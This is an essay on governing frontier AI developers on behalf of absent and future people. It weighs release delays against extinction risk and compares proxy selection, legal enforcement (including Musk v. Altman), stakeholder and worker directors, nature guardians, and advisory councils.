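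The size of the future population matters, but less than one might expect. At a risk reduction of 0.02 points, about 17 billion future people are enough for the proxy for both groups to favour delay. The weight given to each future person can matter just as much. If a future person counts for less than 17% of a living one, the proxy favours release. Discounting future lives at 3% a year would give someone born 60 years from now almost exactly that weight.

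For the living alone, the answer depends on whether the proxy counts lives or years of life. Suppose extinction would take 40 years of life from the average living person, while the treatments would mostly help old people and give each of them 10 more years. The delay then saves 64 million years of life and loses 50 million, so even the proxy for the living would choose to wait.

The benefits of AI could also be much larger than the example assumes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI far more capable than humans if only existing people count. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If a year's delay meant losing all those lives, even the proxy for 108 billion people would choose release, because the delay would save only 21.6 million.

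In his simplest model, Bostrom assumes that such AI would end ageing, and compares 40 more years of life without it to 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If successful AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. When he allows safety to improve over time, waiting is often worthwhile. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if it improves quickly and waiting achieves little if it barely improves. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

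In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not endorse this perspective as his overall view and describes it as a possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'". His results are therefore a good guide to what a proxy for the living might argue, but a poor guide to what a company should do.

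Attitudes to risk matter too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who must decide whether to build AI that could cause immediate extinction but would otherwise make everyone much richer. The planner accepts almost no risk of extinction if extra wealth quickly loses its value to people who already have plenty, but accepts much more if extra wealth keeps more of its value. Greater patience also makes the planner accept more risk, because the rewards of rapid growth lie in the future. A proxy who cares about the long term will therefore not necessarily be cautious.

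The 0.02 points is the least reliable number in the example, because nobody can measure the effect of a year's delay on extinction risk that precisely. Some of the writers Bostrom discusses think superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, while others argue about a risk of one in ten. If a competitor releases a similar model anyway, the delay may barely reduce the risk, although the competitor might then supply some of the treatments. Whoever estimates the risk may influence the decision more than the person who chooses which people count.

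### Separate proxies, stated weights or a narrow mandate

A company that promises to serve "humanity" has not said which of these calculations it will use. Interests also differ among the living. Bostrom finds that old and sick people generally gain from an earlier launch because they may not survive a wait, while young people have time to wait for better odds. In the worked example, 5 million patients die because of the delay, and everyone else becomes slightly safer. If people knew whether they would need the treatments and voted selfishly, almost all of the living would vote for delay, even though release would save more of their lives in total.

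One response is to appoint separate proxies, perhaps one for the living and one for future people. Each can argue for one group without trading its needs against the other's, and the rest of the board can see where the proxies disagree. In the example, though, their votes would cancel out, leaving the decision to the company's other directors. If both had to consent to a release, the proxy for future people would win. The balance between the two groups then depends on the voting rule, which the company still has to choose.

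Another response is to have one proxy with a published weighting. Outsiders could check whether the proxy followed it, and the company could not easily change it when a launch was at stake. But a weighting can sound more generous than it is. For example, Rose's definition of a government proxy requires at least as much weight for future people as for all other constituents combined. If a company gave the two groups exactly equal weight, each of the 100 billion future people would count for 8% of a living person. The delay would then be worth 3.2 million lives, and the proxy would favor release.

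The remaining option is to limit the proxy's mandate to preventing irreversible harm. This fits the best-interests standard well, because survival and the freedom to choose are among the few needs a proxy can confidently attribute to future people. It also avoids guessing how many of them there will be. But the deaths of 5 million patients are irreversible too, so the mandate would have to specify harms that humanity as a whole could not recover from. It would also need a risk threshold, since no release is risk-free. In the example, a threshold of 0.01 points would stop the release, but one of 0.05 would not.

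The narrow mandate seems the best of the three for a proxy that can halt a release, because the proxy would have to judge only one kind of danger instead of the whole future of humanity. But the proxy would not speak for the patients, so someone else would have to put their case before a halt took effect. Any halt should also have an end date, and the proxy should have to justify any extension. Bostrom warns that a pause meant to be brief can become permanent, in which case future people would lose the treatments too.

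## How proxies are chosen and to whom they answer

Even a narrow mandate, such as halting releases that could do irreversible harm to humanity, needs a proxy to interpret it. The people it protects cannot choose the proxy, so someone else has to, and whoever chooses gains influence over how strictly the proxy interprets the mandate. A company could leave the choice to its managers, the sitting members of the guardian body, a public authority, outside organisations or a lottery. The guardian body is the board, trust, foundation or committee that protects absent parties or a public mission against the company's other interests.

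### Five ways to choose a proxy

Managers know what the work requires. A chief executive who needs somebody able to read a report on a model's hacking skills probably knows several such people and can persuade one to accept, so appointment by managers is quick and tends to produce technically able proxies. But it gives the people the proxy has to check influence over who is chosen. Out of thirty qualified candidates, they can pick the one who already believes in releasing models quickly, and that person will then approve a launch in good faith. Outsiders will find it hard to object, because the proxy is honest, qualified and under no pressure.

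The sitting board members of many universities and charitable foundations fill vacancies themselves, and Anthropic's trustees also elect their own successors. This prevents managers from replacing a stubborn member with an agreeable one, and the people choosing know from experience what the job demands. The founders' influence can last a long time, though, because they usually choose the first members, who choose the next. Shared mistakes can also persist. If all the members wrongly believe that a certain test reliably detects dangerous behaviour, they are likely to dismiss a candidate who doubts it as poorly informed.

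A minister, regulator or court could appoint the proxy, much as courts appoint guardians for children. Congress did something similar in 1962, when it let the American president name three of the fifteen directors of Comsat, a private satellite company. Government appointment gives influence to elected officials and, indirectly, to voters who own no shares. Officials can also draw on intelligence about hostile governments that a company would not have. But the government may want to buy the model, or want a national company to beat a foreign one, and a new administration can replace careful appointees with loyal ones. An appointee of the American president also has no particular reason to consider young children in other countries.

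Outside organisations know things that managers and officials don't. A hospital association could nominate someone who has seen what a cyberattack does to a ward, and a patients' group could nominate someone who will argue against delay. An organisation can also withdraw a nominee who neglects the job. However, someone must choose the organisations, and a company could favour friendly ones or make them dependent on its grants. Nominees may also put their organisation's living members ahead of unborn people. In Rose's survey of government proxies, councils made up of such organisations survived more often than independent experts. That may be because the organisations defended them, or because the councils caused governments less trouble.

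A lottery gives nobody influence over who becomes the proxy. Ordinary people chosen this way have no career in the industry to protect, but most will know little about AI at first, so whoever briefs them gains influence. The people who decline to serve may differ from those who accept. Small groups can also be unrepresentative by chance. If a lottery drew nine people from the whole world, there would be about a 15% chance that none lived in Africa, where nearly a fifth of humanity lives.

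A company can combine these methods. Outside organisations could draw up a list of technically qualified people, and a court or a lottery could pick the proxy from it. Managers could comment on the list but not remove names. This would take longer and probably miss a few good candidates, but it would prevent people with a stake in a release from choosing the proxy. That tradeoff seems worthwhile when the proxy has the power to halt the release.

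### What accountability consists of

Accountability for a decision has three parts: a duty to explain it, someone able to judge the explanation, and a sanction if the explanation is found inadequate. A chief executive who delays a launch, for example, must explain the delay to the board, which can question the reasons and dismiss the executive if it finds them inadequate. The principals, the people on whose behalf someone acts, usually judge the explanation themselves or choose who does.

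The principals of a proxy for the unborn do not exist yet, so living people have to hold the proxy to account on their behalf. The proxy can explain its decision to living readers. Whoever judges that decision has to understand the evidence and have little to gain from the launch, which rules out most of the people who normally judge a company's decisions. Any sanction has to come while the proxy is still in office, or at least alive. Different people can fill these roles. Journalists might examine the proxy's reasons, for example, while only a court could remove the proxy.

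A fair judge has to look at how the proxy decided, including whether it read the test results and applied the same risk threshold as last time, because outcomes are an unreliable guide. In the worked example above, a year's delay reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 5,000, so in 4,999 cases out of 5,000 the proxy's decision would make no difference to whether humanity survived. Even if the proxy was right to order the delay, the only visible outcomes would almost always be lost revenue and patients who went without treatment. Proxies rewarded for good outcomes would therefore learn to approve launches.

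### Who can go to court

The law can supply a sanction, but who may ask a court to impose it depends on the legal form of the guardian body.

If the body is a charity, as the OpenAI Foundation is, a state attorney general supervises it. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the litigator Tyler Whitmer explains that under Delaware law a charity's directors owe a fiduciary duty to the beneficiaries of its mission, and the attorney general enforces that duty. Attorneys general have this authority over a company only through the charity that controls it, so their authority shrinks if the two separate. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used it to make OpenAI change its restructuring plan. But both are elected officials who answer to voters in their own states, and they can decline to bring a case.

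Few other people can sue. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, limits such suits to public officers like the attorney general, fellow or successor trustees, the settlor (the person who created the trust) and anyone else with a "special interest" in enforcing it. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a federal ruling from January 2026, quotes this rule and explains that California's courts wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Under this rule, the more people a charity exists to benefit, the harder it is for any one of them to enforce its promises. A child in Jakarta, for example, probably has no special interest in OpenAI's mission, because everyone else on earth shares the child's interest.

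A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so it has no beneficiaries who could complain. Unless the purpose is charitable, no attorney general supervises it either. Because nobody could enforce them, English judges long refused to uphold most non-charitable purpose trusts. Many American states now allow them and let a person named in the trust document, or a court appointee if it names nobody, enforce the purpose. The trust's creator can therefore choose the enforcer, perhaps a university or a children's charity. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that the company and sufficiently large groups of its shareholders could enforce the Long-Term Benefit Trust, although the Trust may have to override the interests of both.

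A public benefit corporation gives outsiders even less, because its directors owe the wider public no duty under section 365 of the Delaware Code. Under section 367, shareholders can sue over how directors balance interests only if they own, individually or together, "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares". If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares with "a market value of at least $2,000,000". An ordinary corporation has no minimum holding for suits that shareholders bring on its behalf, according to Open Casebook.

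The two thresholds differ enormously for a large company. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares in May 2026, when The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* put its value at $852 billion, so the plaintiffs would have needed about $17 billion of its stock. If a company of that size were listed, a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could together meet the threshold for listed companies. Selling shares to the public may increase the pressure for profit, but it also reduces the stake needed to bring this kind of suit. The thousand shareholders would generally have to own their shares before a dispute arose, because Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when it made the decision they are challenging.

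Even then they would face a lenient standard. Under section 365, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director whose shares would gain from a launch can still count as disinterested. If the director has no conflict, a failure to balance the interests properly is neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the company's charter says it is. Delaware companies can protect directors from paying damages for lesser breaches, so a successful suit would probably lead to a court order but no damages. Whitmer thinks a suit against OpenAI is now more likely to succeed because its charter puts the safety mission above profit in matters of safety and security.

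### Musk v. Altman

The best-known attempt to enforce an AI charity's mission came from a donor, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. According to the ruling on FindLaw, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Musk sued in August 2024, claiming he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, of breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft, a major investor, of aiding a breach of duty. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal.

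OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest, such as trustees. In 2005 another court let a donor sue over a professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles, had not filled as agreed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on these cases and the Restatement when she ruled that Musk had standing as a settlor.

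OpenAI also objected that Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, and the donor can only advise on where it should go. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She added that denying him standing would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

The right to enforce a trust matters only if a trust exists, and a gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create one. Much therefore depended on whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, according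 to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she left the question for trial.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to decide this on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the three-year claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. He said he had grasped the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent him a term sheet for the new company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019. The judge had earlier declined to dismiss the case as late because Musk's account put his claims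 within the time limit, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. They also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

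Musk promised to appeal but normally could not do so until his antitrust claims in the same case were resolved. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's Chinese-language *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that, as of August 2026, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. A law professor says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The higher court would therefore review the judge's own decision.

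The standing ruling helps donors, although other courts may disagree with it, but it doesn't help people who gave no money and would suffer if a charity abandoned its mission. Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival's claim can still be true, and few people without a commercial motive could afford such a case. But a rival decides when to sue and whether to settle based on its own business interests, and may drop a good case in exchange for something the absent parties don't need.

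The time limit is a problem for more patient enforcers too. An organisation can drift from its mission in small steps, and by the time someone has enough proof to sue, the deadline may have passed. Musk sued too late even though he had been co-chair of OpenAI and had received drafts of its plans. An outsider with less information might get more time, since the limit runs from when a plaintiff discovers the breach or should have discovered it, but most outsiders have no standing to sue.

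### Independence and its price

If investors want to remove a proxy for halting a launch and have the power to do it, the halt will last only until they do, and a proxy who expects this may never order one. A proxy whom neither investors nor managers can remove is free to refuse them, but also to skip the test reports or prolong a halt to avoid admitting a mistake.

Giving a third party the power to remove a proxy helps only if that party is attentive and disinterested, and someone must then oversee the third party. Oversight has to end somewhere, and if it ends with a court or public official, the final decision at least rests with someone who does not lose money when a launch is late.

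Defenders of independent proxies can point to judges, whom we protect from dismissal so that they can make unpopular decisions. The comparison is only partly fair, because a higher court can overturn a judge's ruling and a legislature can often change the law the judge applied, whereas a company's proxy may have nobody who can overrule it. The proxy may also be one of only a few people who have seen the evidence.

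The rules for judges suggest a compromise. Nobody should be able to remove a proxy for a decision within its mandate, but someone should be able to remove it for neglecting the work, hiding a conflict of interest or exceeding the mandate. This protects the proxy when a launch is at stake without protecting laziness or bad faith. However, a diligent proxy with poor judgment would keep the job. That is tolerable if the proxy can only order a halt that soon expires, but much harder to accept if it appoints most of the board, because its mistakes could then affect everything the company does for years.

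### Substitutes for the missing principals

Four devices might do some of the work that the unborn cannot do for themselves.

| Device | To whom the proxy explains | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The public | Any reader | Damage to reputation |
| Fixed terms | Nobody, unless the rules require it | Whoever fills the seat | Loss of the seat, if the term is renewable |
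| Outside audit | The auditor | The auditor | None, unless someone acts on the findings |
| Removal by a court | The court | A judge | Loss of the seat |

Publishing reasons takes little effort and lets people in any country object. It works best if the proxy must also explain why it allowed a release, since a proxy that never intervenes would otherwise have nothing to publish. Some reasons are dangerous to publish, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could help others make one. The proxy could publish a summary and give the full version to an auditor. It also matters who chooses the standard by which the proxy is judged. Under section 366 of the Delaware Code, the board of a public benefit corporation sets the objectives and the measures it then uses to report its own success. A proxy that chose its own measures in this way could explain its decisions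 at length without ever failing by those measures.

Fixed terms remove bad proxies without anyone having to prove fault. But if the terms are renewable, proxies who want to stay have a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. A single long term avoids this but removes the threat of non-renewal, and a proxy nearing its end may be thinking about a job in the industry. The value of fixed terms also depends on how proxies are selected, because regular turnover can give control to whoever fills the vacancies. If five trustees serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so managers who fill the vacancies will have chosen a majority within three years.

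An outside auditor can check things that readers of a published statement cannot, such as whether managers gave the proxy a bad test result and how long the proxy spent reviewing it. Delaware lets a public benefit corporation require outside certification in its charter or bylaws but does not oblige it to. An auditor whom the company hires and pays has the same reason to be agreeable as a proxy whom managers appoint. A guardian body with its own money could hire the company's auditor, but someone else would have to hire an auditor for the guardian body.

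Removal by a court is the only one of the four that combines an explanation, a disinterested judge and a binding sanction. But it is slow. Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict, and the jury never considered what Altman had done. Judges are also better at recognising dishonesty than at deciding whether three more months of testing were necessary. And a court cannot act until someone with standing brings a case. For most guardian bodies, that means an investor or an attorney general who has many other charities to supervise.

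A company could deal with that last difficulty when it creates the proxy by naming an enforcer in the founding document, paying the enforcer's costs in advance and giving it access to the proxy's records, so that it learns of neglect before a deadline passes. Someone would have to choose the enforcer too, but a court could choose a competent one without knowing much about AI, because the enforcer would only have to check that the proxy was doing its job.

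## Stakeholder directors with a vote on the board

A company that wants absent parties to share in its decisions can reserve a voting seat on the board for someone who represents them. In 1988, the sociologist William Evan and the philosopher Edward Freeman proposed a board made up entirely of such representatives. Employees, customers, suppliers, shareholders and the local community would each elect a director, whom they could later recall. Freeman had earlier argued, with Reed in *Stockholders and Stakeholders* (1983), for voluntary improvements in how directors behave instead of structural changes made by law.

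Evan and Freeman chose these groups because a company needs them to survive and succeed. People born in 2060 and a foreign hospital that never buys from the company get no seat, because the company can easily survive without their goodwill.

The sixth director in Evan and Freeman's proposal, the "metaphysical director", is the closest thing to a seat for the unborn. This director represents the corporation itself, especially its long-term health, and is chosen unanimously by the other five directors because the seat has no voters. A company could fill a seat for future people in the same way, so that no single group could install an ally. But the shareholders' director could reject anyone likely to vote for an expensive delay. If all five groups expected to gain from early releases, they could agree on a proxy who would never oppose one.

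### Divided loyalty

Under both Delaware and English law, a director appointed by one group to speak for it owes the company the same duties, including loyalty, as every other director. Evan and Freeman wanted to change this by making each director responsible for the interests of all stakeholders.

Stakeholder directors can question managers and record a dissent like any other director, but they are much less free to disclose what they learn. Board papers are confidential, so a director who reads a bad test result generally cannot share it without the company's permission. Delaware courts have sometimes let a director who represents an investor share information with that investor, but a director who represents unborn people has no one to report to. Regulators and journalists could act on a warning, but a director who tells them may breach a duty unless a whistleblower law applies.

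The duty also bars stakeholder directors from promising a vote to the group in advance, and requires them to support what they honestly believe is best for the company. In an ordinary company, they therefore cannot vote for a delay that would help people in 2060 but hurt the business, even though those people most need a proxy when their interests conflict with the company's. A public benefit corporation gives its directors more room, and an English company can write purposes other than its shareholders' benefit into its constitution. Someone who sits on two boards, as some OpenAI directors do, owes duties to both organisations.

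### How often one vote decides

Suppose a board has seven members, one of them a proxy, and decides by simple majority. Each of the other six can vote for or against a release, which gives 2^6 = 64 possible combinations. The proxy's vote decides the outcome only if the others split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64. If all combinations are equally likely, the proxy decides about 31% of the time.

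That figure is too high because it is based on every other director voting independently, with even odds of voting for or against. Directors who share an employer, an investor or a view of the market tend to vote together.

| How the other six vote | Chance that the proxy's vote decides |
|---|---|
| Independently, each equally likely to vote either way | 31% |
| Three as a bloc, the other three independently and evenly | 12.5% |
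| Independently, each 80% likely to favour release | 8% |
| Independently, each 90% likely to favour release | 1.5% |
| Four or more as a bloc | 0% |

A second seat gives proxies considerably more influence. Two proxies who vote together on the same board of seven decide the outcome in 20 of the 32 ways the other five directors can vote, or 62.5%. They still lose whenever four of the other directors vote together against them.

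The arithmetic also depends on the board voting on the release. If managers may release a model unless the board stops them, the proxy has to get a motion to halt the release onto the agenda and then persuade three colleagues to support it.

However, a director can influence decisions without casting the deciding vote. Colleagues may change a proposal to avoid a dispute with the director, or because the director persuades them. The best evidence on whether this happens often enough to matter comes from directors who represent workers.

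### What worker directors changed

Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations, however small, had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can dismiss them. A reform then abolished this rule for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones, which created something close to an experiment. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared firms incorporated in the two years before the cutoff with those incorporated in the two years after.

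The comparison is unusually good because the firms did not choose their group. The cutoff came from a last-minute political compromise, and the researchers found no sign that founders timed their incorporation around it. They also checked their results against limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, in case older and younger firms differed for some other reason. Workers held about 30% of the board seats in small listed firms founded before the reform, and 3% in those founded after it.

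Worker directors had no measurable effect on wages. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the workers each firm employed, their main estimates were close to zero and ruled out an increase of more than about 4%. Workers' share of the income their firms generated did not rise either.

Jäger and colleagues found that firms with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, which contradicts a well-known prediction. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1979 that workers with a say in running a firm would consume its assets, and that investors would respond by withholding capital. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, put the difference in capital at 40 to 50%. The final version has fairly clear evidence of an increase in fixed assets per worker, but the margin of error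 for total fixed assets includes zero.

One explanation for the absence of higher wages is that a third of the seats gives workers little power over anything the shareholders' directors care about. An older study of the coal and steel industries, where a 1951 law gave workers half the seats, found wages about 6% higher, which fits this explanation, although the study relied on industry averages. Another is that worker directors had influence but used it for something else. A worker representative at Siemens described the aim as protecting the company in the long run through investment and innovation. The German data cannot settle which explanation is right, especially since supervisory boards reach most decisions unanimously, and a unanimous vote may follow either a real compromise or a minority's decision to stop objecting.

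The study is evidence against the common objection that stakeholder seats will damage the company. Firms with worker directors survived as long as other firms, and earlier surveys found that many employers valued the knowledge that workers brought to the board.

Worker directors are a weak guide to how directors representing unborn people would perform. Workers elect their directors and can vote out any who neglect them. They can also say what they want, and unions train many of their representatives. Worker directors often sit on the works council too, the body that negotiates with management over working conditions, and they report that what they learn on the board helps them there. Unborn people can't elect a proxy or tell one what they want, and the proxy would have no union for support and no similar council in which to use what they learn.

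Workers also want the company to prosper, because their jobs depend on it. This may explain why their directors did not reduce investment, but workers have little reason to slow a profitable company down for the sake of strangers. Employees of an AI developer who own its shares may want an early release as much as outside investors do. A director for the unborn would have to serve without being elected and, in the hardest cases, vote against the company's financial interests.

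### Directors for nature and future generations

A few small companies have come closer to giving absent and unborn people a proxy on the board. In September 2022 Faith In Nature, a British maker of soap and hair care products with about 100 employees, put a "Nature Guardian" on its board. House of Hackney, a British interiors company, added a representative for both nature and future generations in November 2023. Only House of Hackney claims to represent unborn people. Boodle Hatfield's *Nature takes a seat in the boardroom* (2022) quotes Faith In Nature's definition of nature as "the natural world and all non-human species that inhabit it".

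The two positions differ more than their publicity suggests. The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Appointing Nature to the Board* (2024) compares the companies' articles of association, the rules for running an English company.

| | Faith In Nature | House of Hackney |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the guardian represents | The natural world and non-human species | Nature, and seven generations of humans, plants and animals |
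| Vote on the board | One, with no veto | None |
| Whether the board can discuss nature matters without the guardian | No | Only if the investors' representative and the board agree |
| Who decides what counts as a nature matter | The board | The articles list the matters |

The boards control the appointments. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Faith in Nature (UK)* explains that the company's amended articles authorise its board to appoint the guardian. At House of Hackney, Stevens & Bolton found that the investors' representative also had significant influence over the choice. That may have changed, since the company's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) announces that it has completed a buyback and secured its independence. In *Nature, Our Director*, House of Hackney writes that it settled the role on terms "the board felt comfortable to sign off".

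*House of Hackney (UK)* (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2025) describes the appointee as a director and does not mention the missing vote. Without a vote, the guardian is closer to an adviser with a guaranteed place at board meetings. A position's title is a poor guide to its powers elsewhere too. The British practice Exploration Architecture has appointed the writer Jay Griffiths as "Director for Future Generations of All Species". Architecture Today describes the role as reviewing projects and helping to decide where the firm's charitable donations go.

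Faith In Nature dealt with divided loyalty by changing the company's purpose. Its directors must now use their best endeavours to benefit nature and limit harm to it, as far as the company's size and resources allow. A guardian who votes for a more expensive but less harmful ingredient can therefore be loyal to both nature and the company. The guardian still has a director's ordinary duties, and Stevens & Bolton point out that a court may expect more care from someone who claims special expertise. This standard is demanding when the claimed expertise covers all of nature, or seven generations.

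Shareholders can remove either arrangement with a 75% vote. Only shareholders or the company can enforce it, so if a board ignored its guardian, the guardian's supporters outside the company could not sue.

### What the guardians changed

Faith In Nature reports on the experiment every year. Its *Nature on the Board Year 2 Report* records that only two decisions went to a vote in the first year. The board unanimously backed a plan to reduce plastic, which led the company to move its best-selling products into aluminium bottles. It also unanimously dropped a plan to produce palm oil, which had proved too expensive.

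In 2024 the Sumatran Orangutan Society proposed a second, larger stage of a research project on sustainable palm oil, and the board decided not to fund it. The guardian agreed on condition that the company set aside the same money for research into alternative oils, and the other directors accepted. They could have outvoted the guardian, so this is the best documented case of the guardian changing a decision that did not need its vote. However, the decision was about how to spend a research budget, and the guardian did not have to stop anything the company wanted to do.

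Faith In Nature's board held no votes in the third year. The company's *Nature on the Board Year 3 Report* explains that it was moving to a new site and struggling to meet demand. The guardian, Juliet Rose, a plant scientist, spent the year on staff training, supplier data and future plans. The company says nobody suggested reducing her powers, which went untested that year.

House of Hackney's results are harder to assess because one of the major steps it lists from its first year with a guardian is a new mission (House of Hackney, 2024), and a mission is easier to change than a product.

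Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the idea. Brontie Ansell, a lawyer, helped design the model through her organisation, Lawyers for Nature, and then served as guardian at both companies. The Earth Law Center, an American group, also worked on the design, supplied one of Faith In Nature's first guardians and now helps other organisations adopt the model. Rose's unedited reply to each of Faith In Nature's reports is a useful safeguard, but her main employer, the Eden Project, runs joint projects with the company. Researchers at the University of Sydney have had access to the board since the first year but had published nothing by December 2025.

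Accounts of Nature's role on the board sometimes differ. Ansell told the lawyer Ben Stansfield in 2024 that Nature had voted on every issue in a product redesign "from start to finish". In its report for that period, the company describes only a handful of votes and explains that directors often settle matters by discussion. Stevens & Bolton read the articles as letting the board decide what counts as a nature matter, while the company reports that the guardian decides. Both may be accurate if the board has this power but leaves the decision to the guardian. In that case, the board could end the practice without amending the articles.

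### Whether the seats are symbolic

In *Nature on the Board*, an article for the Earth Law Center, Michael Broderick argues that a nature proxy is "not merely symbolic", because the proxy has legal duties and can question decisions and propose policies. Rose argues that colleagues find it harder to forget nature when someone in the room represents it. The company's buyers, for instance, began asking what Nature would say and chose suppliers who restore koala habitats, although neither the guardian nor the board had asked them to. *Learning Session 8*, repatterningcollective's summary of a 2025 discussion with Ansell, likewise attributes the proxy's influence more to questions than to votes, because directors start to adjust their proposals before a meeting when they expect questions.

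This is plausible, and it is how a good minority director would work. But Faith In Nature, whose name suggests an existing commitment to the environment, might have bought the same ingredients anyway. The company acknowledges that some people think so, but says that at its size it would "absolutely not" have done as much without the guardian. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no comparison group like the one in the German study. According to the same summary of the discussion with Ansell, the role can become tokenistic if the organisation is not committed to it, and much depends on who holds it.

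A clear test of the guardian's vote would be a profitable decision that the company wanted and the guardian blocked. Neither company has reported one. Ansell told Stansfield that Nature "has never ever had to say no". She explained that the guardian and the sustainability director nearly always agree, and that they settle the plan and the budget with other managers before the board meets. Broderick goes further and calls the arrangement a win for everyone, profits included. If that were always true, a company that understood its own interests would need only good advice. A vote matters when one side has to lose, and these boards have not yet shown how they would handle such a conflict.

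Calling the guardian's role symbolic is therefore too strong for Faith In Nature, where the guardian won at least one concession, and unproven for House of Hackney. Neither case is much of a guide to how a frontier AI developer would decide whether to hold back a model while a rival prepares to launch. Faith In Nature invited its critic in, and its customers like the idea, so its guardian could hurt the company by resigning and explaining why. A resignation would do less harm to an AI developer whose customers mainly want the best model, and the departing director would still have to keep the test results confidential.

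## Advisory councils without a vote

A company can also use an advisory council to consult people who speak for absent parties, without giving them seats on the board. Council members have no vote, so they can't break a tie on the board as a director can. They can still change a decision if they know something the managers don't, if they publish their reasons, if people the company depends on respect their opinion, or if the company fears they will resign.

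### How advice changes a decision

Information from advisers has the most effect early. A virologist advising an AI developer might notice, before training begins, that the data include instructions for growing dangerous viruses, and managers who had missed this would probably be glad to remove them. The managers must share their plans while changes are still easy to make, and they must want to avoid the harm. If they already know of the danger and have accepted it, a warning will make little difference.

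Publishing a council's advice lets outsiders, such as regulators, ask the company why it went ahead with a release the council opposed. The council needs the right to publish without the company's permission, and the company should have to respond by a deadline so that it can't wait until people lose interest. Advisers are usually freer to speak than directors because they owe the company no fiduciary duty, but a confidentiality agreement can remove that freedom.

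A council's criticism can hurt a company's reputation only if customers, employees or regulators care what the council thinks. Its members also need some standing of their own, because criticism from unknown people does a company little harm.

Resignation is the only sanction that advisers control themselves. The threat works only if the company believes the members will carry it out, and if losing them would cost more than giving way. For example, if postponing a launch would cost a company $500 million, and losing its whole council would cost it $100 million in customers and staff, the company would launch and let the council go. Members can also resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see the company's plans. Resignation is therefore a poor defence against a series of small steps, none of which seems worth leaving over.

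### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019) reports that the council was to review projects and report on whether they broke the company's AI principles, but could not veto them. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) lists eight members, including an economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

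Google seems to have wanted frank advice. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the council, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was going to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition. Google told her it had looked for people who would say exactly what they thought but also change their minds when they learned something new.

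Google's AI ethics council never met. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

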